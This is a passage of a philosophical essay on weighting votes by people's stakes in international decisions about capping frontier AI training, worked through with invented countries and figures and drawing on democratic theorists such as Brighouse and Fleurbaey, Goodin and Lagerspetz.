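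This reply seems to confuse an interest in a subject with a stake in a decision. The people of A and B may value electricity equally, but lifting the cap threatens the supply only in B. Lefkowitz's argument is much stronger when a danger could kill everyone. Each person would then lose about the same, and that loss could outweigh every other difference between them, so weighting by stakes would itself give nearly equal votes.

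Opponents of unequal votes also need to explain why they accept other kinds of unequal power. Many of them support judicial review, which lets judges strike down laws that a majority has passed. The philosopher Richard Arneson called this "just plural votes by other means". In *Judicial review, plural weighted voting, and democracy*, Borgebund and Matravers looked for a way to accept judicial review while rejecting plural votes and found none that fully satisfied them. One difference they consider is that courts give people a hearing when a law may violate their rights. Someone who would let a court protect B from A's majority could appeal to that difference, but they would still have given up strictly equal power.

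People could also use equal votes to choose the weights. Borgebund and Matravers mention a proposal by Heyd and Segal that people vote on who should have more votes on a particular issue. *Equality, Bias, and the Right to an Equal Say* argues that unequal votes in a two-stage system can satisfy Christiano's requirements of publicity and equality. Choosing weights this way would answer much of the worry about outsiders imposing them. But if the people of A and B voted on weights for the cap, A's 40 million could refuse B the extra votes. Voters might be fairer if they chose a general rule before knowing which decisions would come up.

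### How much say is enough

Bengtson and Nielsen usually end up with equal votes too, but they don't value equality for its own sake. They point out that everyone has an equal say in a country where no one can vote, and the problem there is that no one has enough say.

They argue that enough say normally requires equal votes because political influence is a *positional good*, meaning that its value to you depends on how much of it others have. If you have one vote, you are a dictator when nobody else has any, but you have the least influence when everyone else has two. Suppose two people vote on how to divide a cake. If one has more than half the votes, it hardly matters whether the other has 49 per cent or 1 per cent.

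One objection is that a small inequality still leaves everyone with enough say. Bengtson and Nielsen consider a country of five million voters in which one random person has two votes. They reply that if the extra vote is too small to leave others with too little say, it is also too small to violate equality in any way that matters, because it would barely change anyone's ability to protect their interests or govern their own life. Neither view therefore has an advantage in this case. But the reply does not show that a person with one vote has too little say when someone else has six.

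The cake example fits countries better than individuals. If everyone votes with their compatriots, B has a fifth of the equal votes and loses every time. Bengtson and Nielsen think influence is what matters, so they accept that a permanent minority may lack enough of it even with an extra vote. Their view could support requiring more than 80 per cent of the votes to lift the cap, so that A could not lift it alone. But B could then keep the cap even if B had almost nothing to lose from lifting it and A had a great deal to gain.

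They also hold that extra well-being cannot make up for too little say. A could not leave B's people without a vote, even if it paid B generous compensation. Even Mill, who wanted unequal votes, objected to leaving anyone out completely. Turner notes that Mill called this a "personal injustice".

A designer who doubts that every inequality leaves someone with too little could combine a minimum vote for everyone with extra votes for stakes. Suppose each person gets one vote plus one more for each unit at stake. People in A then have two votes each and people in B have seven. A wins by 80 million to 70 million, whereas B won when only stakes counted. With these figures, B wins only if the minimum is less than two-thirds of a vote, so a minimum that seems merely symbolic can decide the result.

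Another difficulty is that each vote has less effect as the electorate grows, until perhaps nobody has enough say. Bengtson and Nielsen reply that there may be reasonable limits to how large an electorate should be. Their reply is sensible for a country but awkward for a worldwide vote on AI, which would have the largest electorate possible.

### Whether wealth would buy votes

Goodin and Tanasoca reject giving people votes in proportion to their material interests because this would "fly in the face of the equalizing impulse" behind democracy. Brighouse and Fleurbaey acknowledge that older systems denied the vote to people without property partly because only taxpayers supposedly had a stake in politics, which gives this objection some support. They also cite shareholders' votes as an existing use of proportionality, but if a body setting AI limits worked like a shareholders' meeting, investors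 would make the decision.

Angell and Huseby give examples of interests that can compete with financial ones. When a rich person wants to build a factory, other people, often many of them, may want to protect wildlife, keep a place for recreation or build affordable housing. A small group of poor people who would lose a site important to their traditional way of life may have more at stake than a billionaire with one investment among many.

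Angell and Huseby also think it reasonable to count autonomy for more when a person has little of it. This helps with the billionaire case, but it is a form of priority for the worse off. They distinguish it from a full theory of distributive justice, which they don't want to build into the weights. Even so, members of an AI body could disagree about how much extra weight to give people with little autonomy, and someone would have to decide before the vote.

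With AI, the harder problem may be ordinary savers. Suppose many pension funds in A own shares in AI companies, so that keeping the cap would make millions of people's retirement less secure. If that raised the average stake in A from 1 unit to 1.6, A would have 64 million votes and would win. These would be real losses to people who are not rich, but counting them would let a country gain votes on AI limits by investing in AI. A body could refuse to count investments made after it announced a vote, which would stop the most obvious attempts to buy influence but would not help with investments made years before.

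Wealth affects politics even when votes are equal. Bengtson and Nielsen note that large differences in wealth can easily create differences in informal influence, and that giving everyone enough say might require at least rough equality in money. A company that can pay for research, advertising and lobbying has influence under every rule on the list. Weighting by stakes could make this worse by also giving the company's investors more votes, unless the weights measure well-being instead of money.

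### Priority for the worse off

Priority weights change the result when richer people have more at stake in total but poorer people would suffer more serious losses. Suppose each person in B would lose three units of well-being instead of six. Separate weights then give 40 million votes for lifting the cap and 30 million against, so the cap is lifted. If each person in A would rise from 100 to 101 units and each person in B would fall from 4 to 1, priority weights based on square roots give A about 2 million votes and B 10 million, so the cap stays.

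The case for this is that losing three units is much worse for someone who has only four. Brighouse and Fleurbaey also argue that if weights ignore social justice, voting will sometimes work against it.

Angell and Huseby object that people who receive extra votes may use them badly. They imagine a disadvantaged voter with a mistaken idea of justice who helps elect a president with the same idea. Her policies make the voter poorer, which gives him more votes at the next election, and he helps re-elect her. Similarly, people in B might vote to lift the AI cap because they expect new jobs, and then lose their savings when attackers break into their banks. Their losses would give them even more weight in the next vote, when they could make the same mistake again.

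Brighouse and Fleurbaey foresaw that people might vote against their interests. They suggest public deliberation to correct factual mistakes, and they also value democracy because it respects people's control over their own lives. Their proposal does not guarantee just results, but no voting rule does. The objection mainly weakens the claim that priority weights reliably promote justice. It is weaker against separate weights because Angell and Huseby defend them on grounds of autonomy, whatever the results.

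Angell and Huseby's objection that priority weights impose a disputed theory of justice is harder to answer. One reply they consider is that the rule is meant for people who already agree about justice. They respond that such people would have little left to vote on. A body could let its members vote on how much priority to give, but it would need a rule for that vote, and A and B would probably want different rules.

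Angell and Huseby also say that if two people are equally well off, priority weights give them equal stakes even when a decision affects one hugely and the other barely. This seems to rest on the misreading of stakes described earlier, because Brighouse and Fleurbaey, in a passage that Angell and Huseby quote, measure stakes by "the impact of decisions on individual advantage". Suppose both people start at 100 units, and the decision would reduce one to 25 and the other to 99. If each person's weight is the drop in the square root of their units, the first person's weight is 10 minus 5, which is 5, and the second's is about 0.05. The first person therefore gets about a hundred times as many votes.

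The criticism would be fair if a body gave every poor country extra votes on every issue. Two equally poor countries would then have the same weight per person even if an AI limit affected only one of them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey discuss giving more power to the poor, but say that weights based on wealth are not obviously a good remedy for an unequal society.

### When each rule is the better choice

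Equal votes are best when everyone has about the same amount at stake, as with a danger that could kill everyone. They are also a reasonable choice when no estimate of stakes would be credible. But the estimates need not be exact. In the vote between A and B, the body only has to know whether each person in B has more than four times as much at stake as each person in A. If the evidence clearly shows that they do, equal votes would produce the wrong result, even if the exact figure is uncertain.

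Giving everyone enough say is most useful when the main danger is that some people will have no influence or will lose every vote. It works better as a minimum than as a complete rule, and the designer should check how the minimum affects the result.

Equal totals suit a permanent body that decides many questions, if different populations care most about different ones. They are a poor choice for a single vote on a cap, or for people who face several serious threats at once.

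When stakes clearly differ in a single vote, separate weights are the best choice if the body can estimate those stakes in terms of well-being and people can challenge the estimates. Priority weights are better only if the members have already agreed how much more a poor person's loss should count. Without that agreement, each side will choose the amount of priority that lets it win.

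## Fixing the decision and listing the people it affects

A stake is the difference between how a person would fare under two options, so a body must specify what it is deciding before it can estimate anyone's stake. Each person in B has six units at stake in lifting the cap, but might have almost nothing at stake in another question about the same models. Whoever writes the question therefore helps set the weights, even if an impartial office does all the measuring.

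### Three questions about one cap

Suppose there is also a country C, with 20 million people, whose companies could build frontier AI within a few years. The table gives invented figures for three questions an international body might ask. Each cell shows what one person has at stake, which side the country takes and how many votes it has.

| Question | A (40 million) | B (10 million) | C (20 million) | Result |
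|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cap training, or leave it uncapped? | 1 unit, no cap: 40 million | 6 units, cap: 60 million | 0.5 units, no cap: 10 million | Cap, by 60 to 50 |
| Set the cap low, or somewhat higher? | 0.8 units, higher: 32 million | 0.5 units, low: 5 million | 0.4 units, higher: 8 million | Higher, by 40 to 5 |
| Let only A's companies build above the cap, or C's too? | 0.3 units, only A's: 12 million | 0.2 units, only A's: 2 million | 3 units, C's too: 60 million | C's too, by 60 to 14 |

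The stake of B's people changes most when the question shifts from whether to have a cap to where to set it. It falls from 6 units to 0.5, because either cap would keep their power grid fairly safe. They are a *population bearing only risk*, people exposed to harm from frontier AI who can expect little or no benefit from it, and having a limit matters more to them than where it is set.

C's stake changes most when the question changes from where to set the cap to who may build above it. It rises from 0.4 units to 3, because under a ban C would lose an industry and depend on A. If an agreement imposed that ban without giving C a vote on the limits, C would be an *excluded state*.

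The last question also assumes that somebody may build a model above the cap. Suppose that any such model would leave each person in B five units worse off. B would have 50 million votes if the choice were between allowing A's companies to build one and allowing nobody to. If the body asks only which companies may build one, B has 2 million of the 74 million votes, which is the correct count for that question.

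### Who should control the agenda

Fung and Gray note that agendas, institutions and resources make some options more available than others. Some contributors to their book would therefore apply the all-affected principle to power in general, not only to explicit decisions.

The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal have made the most sustained argument of this kind about AI. In *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, they object to judging proposals only by whether they prevent harm or raise productivity, because that approach treats governance as carrying out an agenda and ignores who set it. They think the people affected by AI should choose the goals of AI governance together.

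In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction*, Erman and Furendal (2023) require a "chain of legitimacy" between those who decide and those who live with the decision. Voters can authorise an institution directly, as when they elect a parliament, and that institution can delegate power to another. The EU's AI Act has such a chain, but Microsoft's internal rules do not, however good they may be. Companies may strengthen democratic values such as transparency, but nobody has authorised them to make decisions for others.

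The AI Act's chain runs only to EU citizens. Erman and Furendal mention that the EU hopes its rules will set the standard elsewhere, but people elsewhere did not elect the European Parliament. A cap that A's parliament adopted would have the same defect for B. An international body would give B a link, but a weak one if B's government were not answerable to its people.

Erman and Furendal also say that the people affected should take part "as equals", which seems to conflict with weighting by stakes. If "as equals" means that a majority of people controls the agenda, A and C, with 60 million of the 70 million people, could together keep B's preferred option off the ballot. It could instead mean that every country, and any large enough group of petitioners, has the same right to propose an option. The body would then weight the votes on those options by stakes. It also wouldn't have to measure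 stakes before any options had been proposed.

An open agenda is safer with separate weights than with equal votes. Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that under equal votes, a series of majority votes on an issue with several dimensions may lead from almost any option to almost any other. AI limits have several dimensions, such as the height of the cap, the licensing rules and the penalties, so a chair who set the order of the votes could control much of the result. With exact weights, each successful vote moves the body to an option with a larger sum, whatever the order. A new option cannot change how two existing ones compare, and it wins only if it is better than both. The main drawback of a long agenda is the work of estimating more stakes.

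Countries without large AI ministries would still need help to write proposals. Noema's *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance* calls for a global public consultation, held mostly online because that is fastest, and the organisers could use it to collect options. The UN's 40-member scientific panel, which has published its first assessment according to Tech Policy Press' *AI Will Affect Everyone's Future. Its Governance Can't Belong to a Few*, could describe what each option would probably do. Neither the consultation nor the panel would guarantee much influence. In *The Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Tallberg, Erman and colleagues (2023) doubt that the public will have a say in the principles of AI governance while companies and private standard-setting bodies play such prominent roles.

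### Packages

Governments often settle several questions in one agreement, which changes the weights again. Suppose, leaving C aside, that A proposes to lift the cap and pay for a fund to protect B's grid. Each person in A would still gain one unit from lifting the cap, and each person in B would still lose six. The fund would leave each person in A half a unit worse off and each person in B 5.5 units better off.

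As a package, the proposal leaves each person in A half a unit better off and each person in B half a unit worse off, so it passes by 20 million votes to 5 million. If the body votes on the two parts separately, it creates the fund by 55 million votes to 20 million and keeps the cap by 60 million to 40 million. The total gain is then 35 million units instead of 15 million. Voting only on the package improves on doing nothing, but it excludes the better option of creating the fund and keeping the cap.

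A might reply that it will pay for the fund only if the cap is dropped. If the body has no power to make A pay, the package may be the best available option, and B's people lose only a little from it. But the body should find out whether A means it, because A gains from saying this whether or not it is true.

Splitting a package of proposals into separate votes can also do harm. In Angell and Huseby's example of three voters and three proposals, everyone would be eight units better off if all three passed, but each one fails when votes count equally. Brighouse and Fleurbaey call this the paradox of the referenda, and weighting the votes avoids it.

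Some questions have to be decided together because the answer to one changes the stakes in another. C's people care a great deal about the height of the cap if their companies aren't allowed to build above it, but little otherwise. The body should compare whole combinations of answers to such questions. Three yes-or-no questions produce eight combinations and 28 pairs to compare, so it would be sensible to combine only the questions that interact.

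### Actual, probable and possible effects

Once the options are settled, the body can ask whom they affect. Counting only the people whom a decision actually affects is circular, because nobody could draw up the list until the vote was over. If the cap stays, nobody's situation changes, so by this rule nobody should have had a vote, but if it goes, the lives of people in A and B change, so all of them should have had one.

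The philosopher Robert Goodin raised this problem in a 2007 article. Lagerspetz's *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* (2015) illustrates it with a choice in which each option changes a different person's situation. Intuitively, both people should vote, whichever option wins. Weighting by stakes gives the same answer and removes the circularity about outcomes, because a person's stake is the difference between the options for them, which exists before anyone votes. The circularity about agendas remains, because someone must choose the options before anyone can tell who has a stake in them. An equal right to propose options doesn't remove this second circularity, but it ensures that nobody's question is excluded in advance.

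Counting the people a decision will probably affect leaves out too many if "probably" means more likely than not. Suppose again that lifting the cap raises the yearly chance of a long blackout in B from 1 to 3 per cent. In any given year, most likely no one there will be affected. But if each person would lose 300 units in a blackout, an extra 2 per cent chance of one is an expected loss of six units, which is all of B's stake in the earlier vote.

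Counting everyone a decision could possibly affect includes B, but it also includes everyone else. Goodin accepted this in 2007, arguing that the list must cover everyone affected by any possible outcome of any agenda the body might have adopted. As Lagerspetz explains the argument, a dollar or an hour spent on one purpose could have gone to any other, so everyone in the world has a possible interest in every decision. Goodin concluded that in principle we should give "virtually everyone a vote on virtually everything virtually everywhere", but admitted that this was impractical. In *Democratically Binding*, Goodin (2011) narrowed the principle slightly to cover everyone whom any possible decision on any possible agenda would probably affect, and still reached a worldwide electorate.

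Dahl saw the same implication in 1970. Fung and Gray retell his story of a friend in Latin America who said, half seriously, that his people should take part in elections in the United States.

Weighting makes Goodin's conclusion much less drastic. A shopkeeper far from A and B might be listed because money spent inspecting data centres could have gone to something she needs, but she would get perhaps a thousandth of a vote. The body would also need only one register of voters, with different weights for each question. That answers Dahl's worry that every decision would need its own electorate.

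Many small stakes can add up to enough votes to change the result. Suppose 8 billion people outside A and B each have a thousandth of a unit at stake in lifting the cap. Together they have 8 million votes, too few to overcome B's margin of 20 million. With three thousandths of a unit each, they have 24 million votes and can decide the result. If those stakes are real, the rule is working as intended, but nobody can measure a difference that small. The body should therefore leave a group off the list only if the highest credible estimate of its *total* stake could not change the result. Judging by how little each person has at stake would be easier but could exclude a group whose total stake is large.

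For a vote on whether to cap training, the list would include at least:

- people in developer states, including those who gain nothing from the models but live with the risk
- people elsewhere who use the models or whose jobs the models could replace
- people in countries that the limit would bar from building frontier AI
- populations bearing only risk, such as the people of B
- children in all these places, and people not yet born

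### Objections to the list

Goodin thinks it does no harm to include people whom a decision doesn't affect. If they vote only on their interests, they have no reason to prefer either side, so they vote at random and cancel each other out. Lagerspetz imagines a thousand people with something at stake and a million with nothing. He objects that the million will not vote at random, because people also vote from prejudice, mistaken beliefs about their interests or a wish to control how others live.

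The argument fails even if the million people with nothing at stake do vote at random. A million random votes typically leave a gap of about a thousand between the two sides. If the thousand people with something at stake were split 600 to 400, the side with 600 would win only about 58 per cent of the time. Weighting votes by stake avoids this because people with nothing at stake get no votes.

Lagerspetz's more serious objection is that we cannot use a principle that includes everyone to decide where to draw boundaries. If the whole world can't vote, it doesn't follow that the next largest group should, because the same practical reasons may count against that group too. He contrasts this with utilitarianism, under which we can work out exactly how far one option falls short of another.

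Stakes give a similar measure. In the vote on whether to have a cap, the three countries have a total of 110 million units at stake. A body made up of A and C would have 60 million people but only 50 million units at stake, while a body made up of B and C would have 30 million people and 70 million units. By this measure, the smaller body comes closer to the ideal. This measure needs a further check, though, because a body could cover most of the stakes and still leave out everyone on one side.

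Another objection is that a decision can affect people without wronging them. *Against the Principle of All Affected Interests* makes this point about arguments for global democracy based on economic interdependence. A baker who loses customers to a better baker hardly deserves a vote on whether the competitor may open. A's 12 million votes for keeping C's companies out may rest on a similar interest in avoiding competition. A body could exclude such interests, but it would have to do so before the vote and for every country. *Equity, Social Justice, and the All Affected Principle* offers one way to narrow the list, by basing inclusion on essential interests in self-development and self-determination.

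Lagerspetz would instead give a right to take part only to people the decision would harm. If the baseline is the present cap, lifting it harms B and benefits A, so B would decide alone, but if the baseline is a world without a cap, introducing one harms A and benefits B, so A would decide alone. Counting gains and losses alike avoids this problem, because the difference between two options is the same whichever one is the baseline.

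The main rival principle is that everyone *subject* to a rule should have a vote on it. For AI limits, this would oddly leave the people of B, who have the most at stake, without a vote, because a cap binds only the companies of A and perhaps C. Goodin and Arrhenius (2024), in *Enfranchising all subjected*, conclude that this principle has serious difficulties of its own and may work best as one part of the all-affected principle.

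### Trustees for children

Children have stakes in AI limits but cannot vote on them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey address this with the more basic principle that everyone's interests should be effectively represented in proportion to their stakes. Competent people represent themselves. Someone who is not yet fully competent casts a share of her votes in proportion to her competence, and a trustee casts the rest. The trustee should be whoever is most likely to account for her interests correctly. A fifteen-year-old with six votes might cast three herself and leave the other three to a trustee.

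Parents would not automatically be the trustees. Brighouse and Fleurbaey think parents know their children's short-term interests well but have no special insight into their long-term political interests. On the main political questions, Brighouse and Fleurbaey would divide children's votes equally among the whole electorate.

That suggestion suits a single country but could reverse a vote between countries. Suppose 8 million of A's 40 million people and 4 million of B's 10 million are children, with the same stakes as the adults around them. The children have 32 million votes in total, 24 million of them in B. If the body spreads all 32 million equally over the adults of both countries, most go to adults in A. If adults use these votes as they use their own, lifting the cap wins by about 59 million votes to 41 million. If each country's adults hold the votes of that country's children, keeping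 the cap wins by 60 million to 40 million. An international body should give children's votes to the adults of their own country.

### Trustees for future people

Lagerspetz would leave future people off the list. He accepts that having someone speak for them might improve decisions, but he does not count this as participation, because future people cannot authorise anyone to speak for them. Brighouse and Fleurbaey can accept that point, because their basic principle requires representation and asks for participation only where it is possible. Goodin similarly wants to enfranchise interests, through guardians if necessary. A guardian must know what those interests are and be willing to act on them even when her own differ.

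In *Future People, the All Affected Principle*, Tännsjö argues that we cannot affect people who live several generations from now, so leaving them out breaks no rule. The non-identity problem is one well-known argument for such a conclusion. Lifting the cap would change where people work and whom they meet, and so which children are born. Someone born in 2150 as a result could hardly complain that lifting the cap had made her worse off, because she would not otherwise have existed.

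The opposite view, that people who might never exist have an interest in existing, makes the stakes enormous. Bowman (2022), in *Studies on the Democratic Boundary Problem*, reports the philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius's finding that if "guardian angels" vote on behalf of future people, some versions of the all-affected principle lead to total utilitarianism. On that view, the best outcome has the largest sum of well-being, however many people share it. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem helps explain why. If never living counts as zero and each guardian's vote is weighted by how good the life would be, weighted majority rule picks the option with the largest total well-being over everyone who would ever live.

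Suppose a trillion people could live in the future, with 50 units of well-being each, and lifting the cap raises the chance of human extinction by one in a million. Their expected loss is 50 million units, so their trustee has 50 million votes, enough to decide the vote between A and B either way. If the added chance is one in a hundred thousand, the trustee has 500 million votes, five times as many as everyone alive in the two countries. But if people who never exist lose nothing, the trustee has no votes on extinction. Philosophers disagree about whether such people lose anything, and the answer chosen would settle the result before anyone voted.

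The trustee would also have to decide which way to vote, because future people can't show which option they prefer. Future people would presumably want humanity to survive, but a trustee might believe that more capable AI would prevent more disasters than it caused. Whoever appointed the trustee could choose the result by appointing someone with an opinion that leads to it.

Brighouse and Fleurbaey would again spread these votes over the whole electorate, which avoids a single powerful trustee. Each of the 50 million people would get ten of the 500 million votes, giving a person in A 11 votes and a person in B 16. But if people used the extra votes as they use their own, A would win by 440 million to 160 million. As future people's stakes grow, this arrangement comes closer to one person, one vote. Voters could cast their trustee votes on a separate ballot and be asked to think only of the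 future, but nobody could check that they did.

Taking extinction out of the weighted vote would be more workable. Members could first set a maximum acceptable extinction risk by equal vote, because everyone alive has about the same to lose, and let specialists judge which options exceed it. Members would then choose among the remaining options with votes weighted by stakes. A trustee for future people could have the right to propose options and demand a second vote, without casting votes for a trillion people. This departs from strict proportionality, and future people would depend on the living to set the maximum low enough.

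## Defining what a person has at stake in an AI limit

Once a body has settled its options and listed the people they affect, it must decide what counts as a gain or a loss. Figures like the one unit that each person in A gains from lifting the cap and the six that each person in B loses depend on several definitions, which the body must choose before it collects any data. Most of these choices can reverse the result.

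### Which interests count

Brighouse and Fleurbaey want stakes to reflect how well people's lives go, but a body that sets voting weights needs a list of things to measure. The list might include income, health, survival (the chance of staying alive) and self-government (people's control over their own lives and their country's affairs). The table divides the totals for A and B among these four interests, using invented figures. People consider everything that matters to them when they vote, so everyone in A votes to lift the cap and everyone in B votes to keep it, whichever interests the body counts.

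| Interests counted | Effect on each person in A | Effect on each person in B | Votes to lift the cap | Votes to keep it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | +1.2 | −1.5 | 48 million | 15 million |
| Health | +0.8 | −2.5 | 32 million | 25 million |
| Survival | −0.6 | −1 | 24 million | 10 million |
| Self-government | −0.4 | −1 | 16 million | 10 million |
| All four | +1 | −6 | 40 million | 60 million |

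The cap is lifted if the body counts any one of the four interests alone, but stays if it counts all four. People in A gain on two interests and lose on the other two, so much of what they have at stake cancels out, while B's losses add up. The strangest result is in the survival row, where the danger to A's own people gives A 24 million votes for lifting the cap, even though lifting it makes everyone less likely to survive. A body that measures only income because it is easy to measure can't assume that its result is close to the one it would get by counting all four interests.

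A full account is harder to apply. Berndt Rasmussen notes that stakes are easier to estimate if well-being consists of a fixed list of goods than if it consists of pleasure or satisfied desires, which depend on people's mental states. A list therefore suits an international body. But Brighouse and Fleurbaey point out that, on many theories of justice, a person's interests depend largely on her own view of what is important. A list of averages will miss some of this view, though she can still express it by voting.

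Self-government is the hardest of the four to define. Brighouse and Fleurbaey include people's interest in running their own lives and in having others recognise them as able to do so. Angell and Huseby add the options a person would have if she changed her plans. On that view, if an agreement stops companies in country C from building frontier AI, a student there who wants to be a nurse loses something, because she can no longer change her mind and build it at one of those companies.

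Her interest in having a vote on the agreement adds nothing to her stake, because she has that vote whichever option wins. It would matter if the options differed in who makes later decisions, for instance if one of them let A's government set all future caps.

Some effects shouldn't count as stakes. The philosopher Andreas Bengtson has argued that Steve Jobs, who received 141 patents after his death, is still affected by patent law. Angell (2024), in *Should We Increase Young People's Voting Power?*, replies that an interest counts only if it has some bearing on how people lead their lives. By that test, only the people who own an AI company, work for it, use its models or live with the risks have a stake in a cap, not the company itself.

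### Net and gross stakes

A person's *gross stake* is her expected gain plus her expected loss. Her *net stake* is the size of the difference between the two. Someone who expects to gain 5 units and lose 5 has a gross stake of 10 and a net stake of 0. Someone who expects only to lose 5 has a stake of 5 on both measures. Weighting influence by gross rather than net stakes therefore favours people for whom AI brings large benefits as well as dangers, many of whom live in developer states, over populations bearing only risk.

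In the table above, each person in A gains 2 units and loses 1, which makes a gross stake of 3 and a net stake of 1. Each person in B has a stake of 6 either way. With gross stakes, A wins by 120 million votes to 60 million and the cap is lifted, although this lowers total well-being by 20 million units. With net stakes, B wins as before. Brighouse and Fleurbaey's theorem requires net stakes because each person's weight must equal the difference in her well-being between the two options, which is 1 unit for each person in A.

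If someone's gains and losses cancel after the body has counted everything, the two options are equally good for that person, who loses nothing when other people choose between them. Gross stakes may still seem fairer when, for example, lifting the cap would make a woman lose her job but cure her illness, because a net stake of 0 gives her no say in a decision that transforms her life. But if the upheaval itself is bad for her, it belongs among her losses, and her net stake is no longer 0.

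Company law has a similar problem with shareholders. *Shareholder Franchise & Transformative Investor Changes* (Hu and Hamermesh, 2024) describes how an investor's "overall economic interest" in a company's shares can be positive, zero or negative, depending on what else the investor owns. Someone who holds a million shares but has bet a larger sum on their price falling would profit from bad management, and still has a million votes. Similarly, a person in A may own shares in an AI company and have a job that its models would replace. Counting only her shares would overstate how much she would gain from lifting the cap, and she might even lose overall.

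When there are more than two options, the theorem needs a separate net stake for each pair. In *Voters with Stakes Can Ward Off Bad Candidates*, Flanigan, Procaccia and Wang (2023) examine what a body can achieve with one number per person. They consider three measures: a person's well-being under her best option, the sum of her well-being under all the options, and the range between her best and worst options. Someone who would have 5 units of well-being under each of three options has no reason to care which one wins. Her maximum is 5 and her sum is 15, but her range is 0, so the range is the natural extension of a net stake.

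Flanigan and colleagues prove that if each person votes for her favourite option and the votes are weighted by range, the winner cannot be arbitrarily bad. With three options, the winner brings at least a third of the total well-being that the best option would, provided that nobody's well-being is below zero. Unweighted votes offer no such guarantee. In the earlier example of keeping, doubling or abolishing the cap, one fixed weight per person led to a total of 10 instead of 14, a loss that is far from the worst case.

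### What is left for the vote to do

Brighouse and Fleurbaey argue that even a body that already knows everyone's stakes must hold a vote, because stakes measure "the intensity but not the direction of individual interests" and voting reveals the direction.

Berndt Rasmussen defends this reply in more detail. To find the best option directly, an assessor would have to know which option is better for each person and by how much, compare those amounts between people and add them up. To set the weights, the assessor only needs to know the amounts and compare them. Voters then indicate which option is better for them, and counting the weighted votes adds up the amounts. An assessor can in principle know how much better one option is for someone without knowing which one it is, just as someone can know that two towns are ten kilometres apart without knowing which is further north.

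Brighouse and Fleurbaey's reply doesn't work for net stakes calculated from gains and losses. An assessor who subtracts an expected loss of six units in B from an expected gain of zero gets minus six, and so knows which option is better for B's people before dropping the minus sign to get the size of their stake. The assessor could add up the signed figures for everyone and announce the result. Estimates for a cap on AI would mostly be of this kind, so the reply largely fails for them.

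It holds better when the evidence shows how much a decision matters to someone but not which option she prefers. Flanigan and colleagues argue that the first is often easier to judge than the second, especially when there are many options. For a cap, the evidence might be how much of a person's work AI can do. If AI can do most of it, the cap probably matters to her, but she could favor or oppose it, because a more capable model could either replace her or make her more productive.

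Suppose a firm in A plans to train half its bookkeepers to supervise AI and dismiss the other half. If the cap is lifted, each bookkeeper will either gain 10 units or lose 10. An assessor who cannot tell the two groups apart gives each bookkeeper an expected gain of 5 and an expected loss of 5, so a net stake of 0. But if the bookkeepers already know which group they are in, each has 10 units at stake and knows how to vote, so the right weight is 10, the gross stake. If nobody knows who will stay, they all face the same even gamble and the right weight is 0.

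So gross stakes are appropriate when the gain and the loss are alternatives and the voter knows which to expect but the assessor doesn't. If the possible gain and loss differed in size, the gross stake would be an average, too high for some bookkeepers and too low for others. Berndt Rasmussen reports a related result by Fleurbaey, that weights proportional to expected stakes give the best expected outcome when the exact stakes are uncertain. Azrieli's *The Price of “One Person, One Vote”* also studies votes in which only the voters know how they value the options. A planner who wants the largest total well-being would typically give those voters unequal weights when their stakes differ.

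Voting also lets people correct an assessor who misjudges whether a change would help or harm them. Suppose the assessor expects lifting the cap to leave each person in B six units worse off, when in fact new models would repair the country's old software and leave each person six units better off. Adding up the estimates would keep the cap. In a vote, if B's people know they would gain, they join A and lift it by 100 million votes to none. Voting does not correct errors in the size of a stake, so if the true gain in B were only one unit, its people would still have six votes each.

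Net stakes are least reliable when they are small differences between large amounts. If someone expects to gain 31 units and lose 30, her net stake is 1. If the loss turns out to be 33, her net stake is 2 in the opposite direction. A body that uses net stakes for the weights should therefore publish gross stakes too, because an estimate needs checking when the gross stake is large and the net stake is small.

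Even well-informed people disagree about whether a limit on frontier AI would help or harm them. Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom's models suggest that, for people alive today, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. Haggstrom, who gives his age as 58 in *Full speed ahead*, sees the race towards superintelligence as a threat to his living to 65 and finds the case for acceleration "abhorrent" in present circumstances. An assessor would have to decide which of them is right about the interests of people their age. In a vote, each can act on their own judgement, and Brighouse and Fleurbaey don't object to that when the conflicting beliefs are all reasonably informed.

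A vote on AI limits would therefore mainly be a check on the assessor. If everyone votes as the assessor predicted, the body learns little, but people have still made the decision themselves.

### What to measure a loss against

For a vote between two options, the body has to predict what would happen under each, which is difficult when one option takes away a right that a country may never have been able to use. The body does not seem to also need a *baseline*, a situation against which to measure gains and losses, because the difference between the options is the same whatever the baseline.

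Country D has 30 million people, little money and no AI companies. An agreement would bar it from building frontier AI. Having its own frontier AI industry would be worth 5 units to each person in D, but the country has only a 2 per cent chance of developing one while the agreement lasts. If the baseline is what D would really have built, each person loses 0.1 units under the ban, so D has 3 million votes. If the baseline is an equal right to build, meaning the industry D would have if it could use that right as A does, each person loses 5 units. D then has 150 million votes, more than A and B together have in the vote on the cap.

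Angell uses the status quo as the baseline but mentions two alternatives: everything the body could possibly have done, and what people are morally entitled to. The choice of baseline matters for a minority that both main parties ignore. Its members fare equally badly whoever wins, so they have no stake in the election if the baseline is the status quo, but they do have a stake if it is what they are entitled to, because both parties leave them with less than that.

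Measuring stakes against the status quo can also overstate them when keeping the status quo isn't an option. If a body must choose between two higher caps, and either would leave each person in B four units worse off than today, each of them has four units at stake compared with today but nothing at stake in the choice between the caps. People in B should therefore have no influence over which higher cap is chosen, but they have a strong reason to propose keeping the present one.

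Under an entitlement baseline, voting weights no longer reflect what countries would gain or lose from the result. D could use its 150 million votes to block an agreement that would bring everyone else 100 million units, although D would actually lose only 3 million. A might likewise claim that it is entitled to use its own inventions, and B that it is entitled to live free of risks created abroad. The body would have to settle these disputes about justice before it could count the votes.

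But a realistic baseline can reward countries for holding others back. If D has little chance of building frontier AI because A refuses to sell it advanced chips, A's refusal also reduces D's votes. The body could avoid this by ignoring obstacles its own members created. If D would have a 10 per cent chance of building frontier AI without A's restrictions, each person in D has 0.5 units at stake and the country has 15 million votes. The body should also count what the right is worth to D even if D never builds frontier AI, for example as leverage in negotiating access to A's models.

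D could also propose another option, in which the countries allowed to build share their income with those that are not. Angell notes that the neglected minority similarly gains a stake as soon as a small party that cares about it appears on the ballot, even if that party is unlikely to win. If income sharing were worth 3 units to each person in D, the country would have 90 million votes when the body chose between a ban with it and a ban without it. D's claim to equal treatment would then count as an option the body could actually choose, and the weights would still match the results.

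### Priority for the worse off

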